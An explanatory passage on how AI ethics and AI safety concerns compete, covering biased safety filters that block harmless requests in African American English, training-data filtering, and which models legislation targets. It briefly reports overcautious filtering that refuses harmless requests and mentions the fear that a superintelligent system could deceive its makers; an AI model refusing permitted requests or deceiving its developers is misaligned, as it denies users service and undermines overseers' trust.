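Safety measures can be biased. Silva and Oduro identify papers from 2020 to 2025 in which hate-speech classifiers, alignment training and training against toxic language harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A stricter filter may block more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones in a dialect that it misclassifies. The researchers who found these problems presented them as ethics problems, so developers who read only safety research may not know about them.

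The two concerns can also call for different uses of the same money. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic text from training data. This could reduce present harms, but someone who fears that a superintelligent system will deceive its makers may expect the filtering to achieve nothing. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* also concedes that some short-term fixes wouldn't work on more powerful systems. Conversely, a pause on training larger models would do nothing about the biased programs that employers and police forces already use.

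Legislators face a similar choice about which systems to regulate. Rules meant to prevent catastrophe usually apply to the largest models, but a small program can also discriminate against millions of people. When California's governor vetoed such a bill in 2024, one of his reasons was that it overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models. A law limited to the largest models would not have covered pymetrics' hiring programs.
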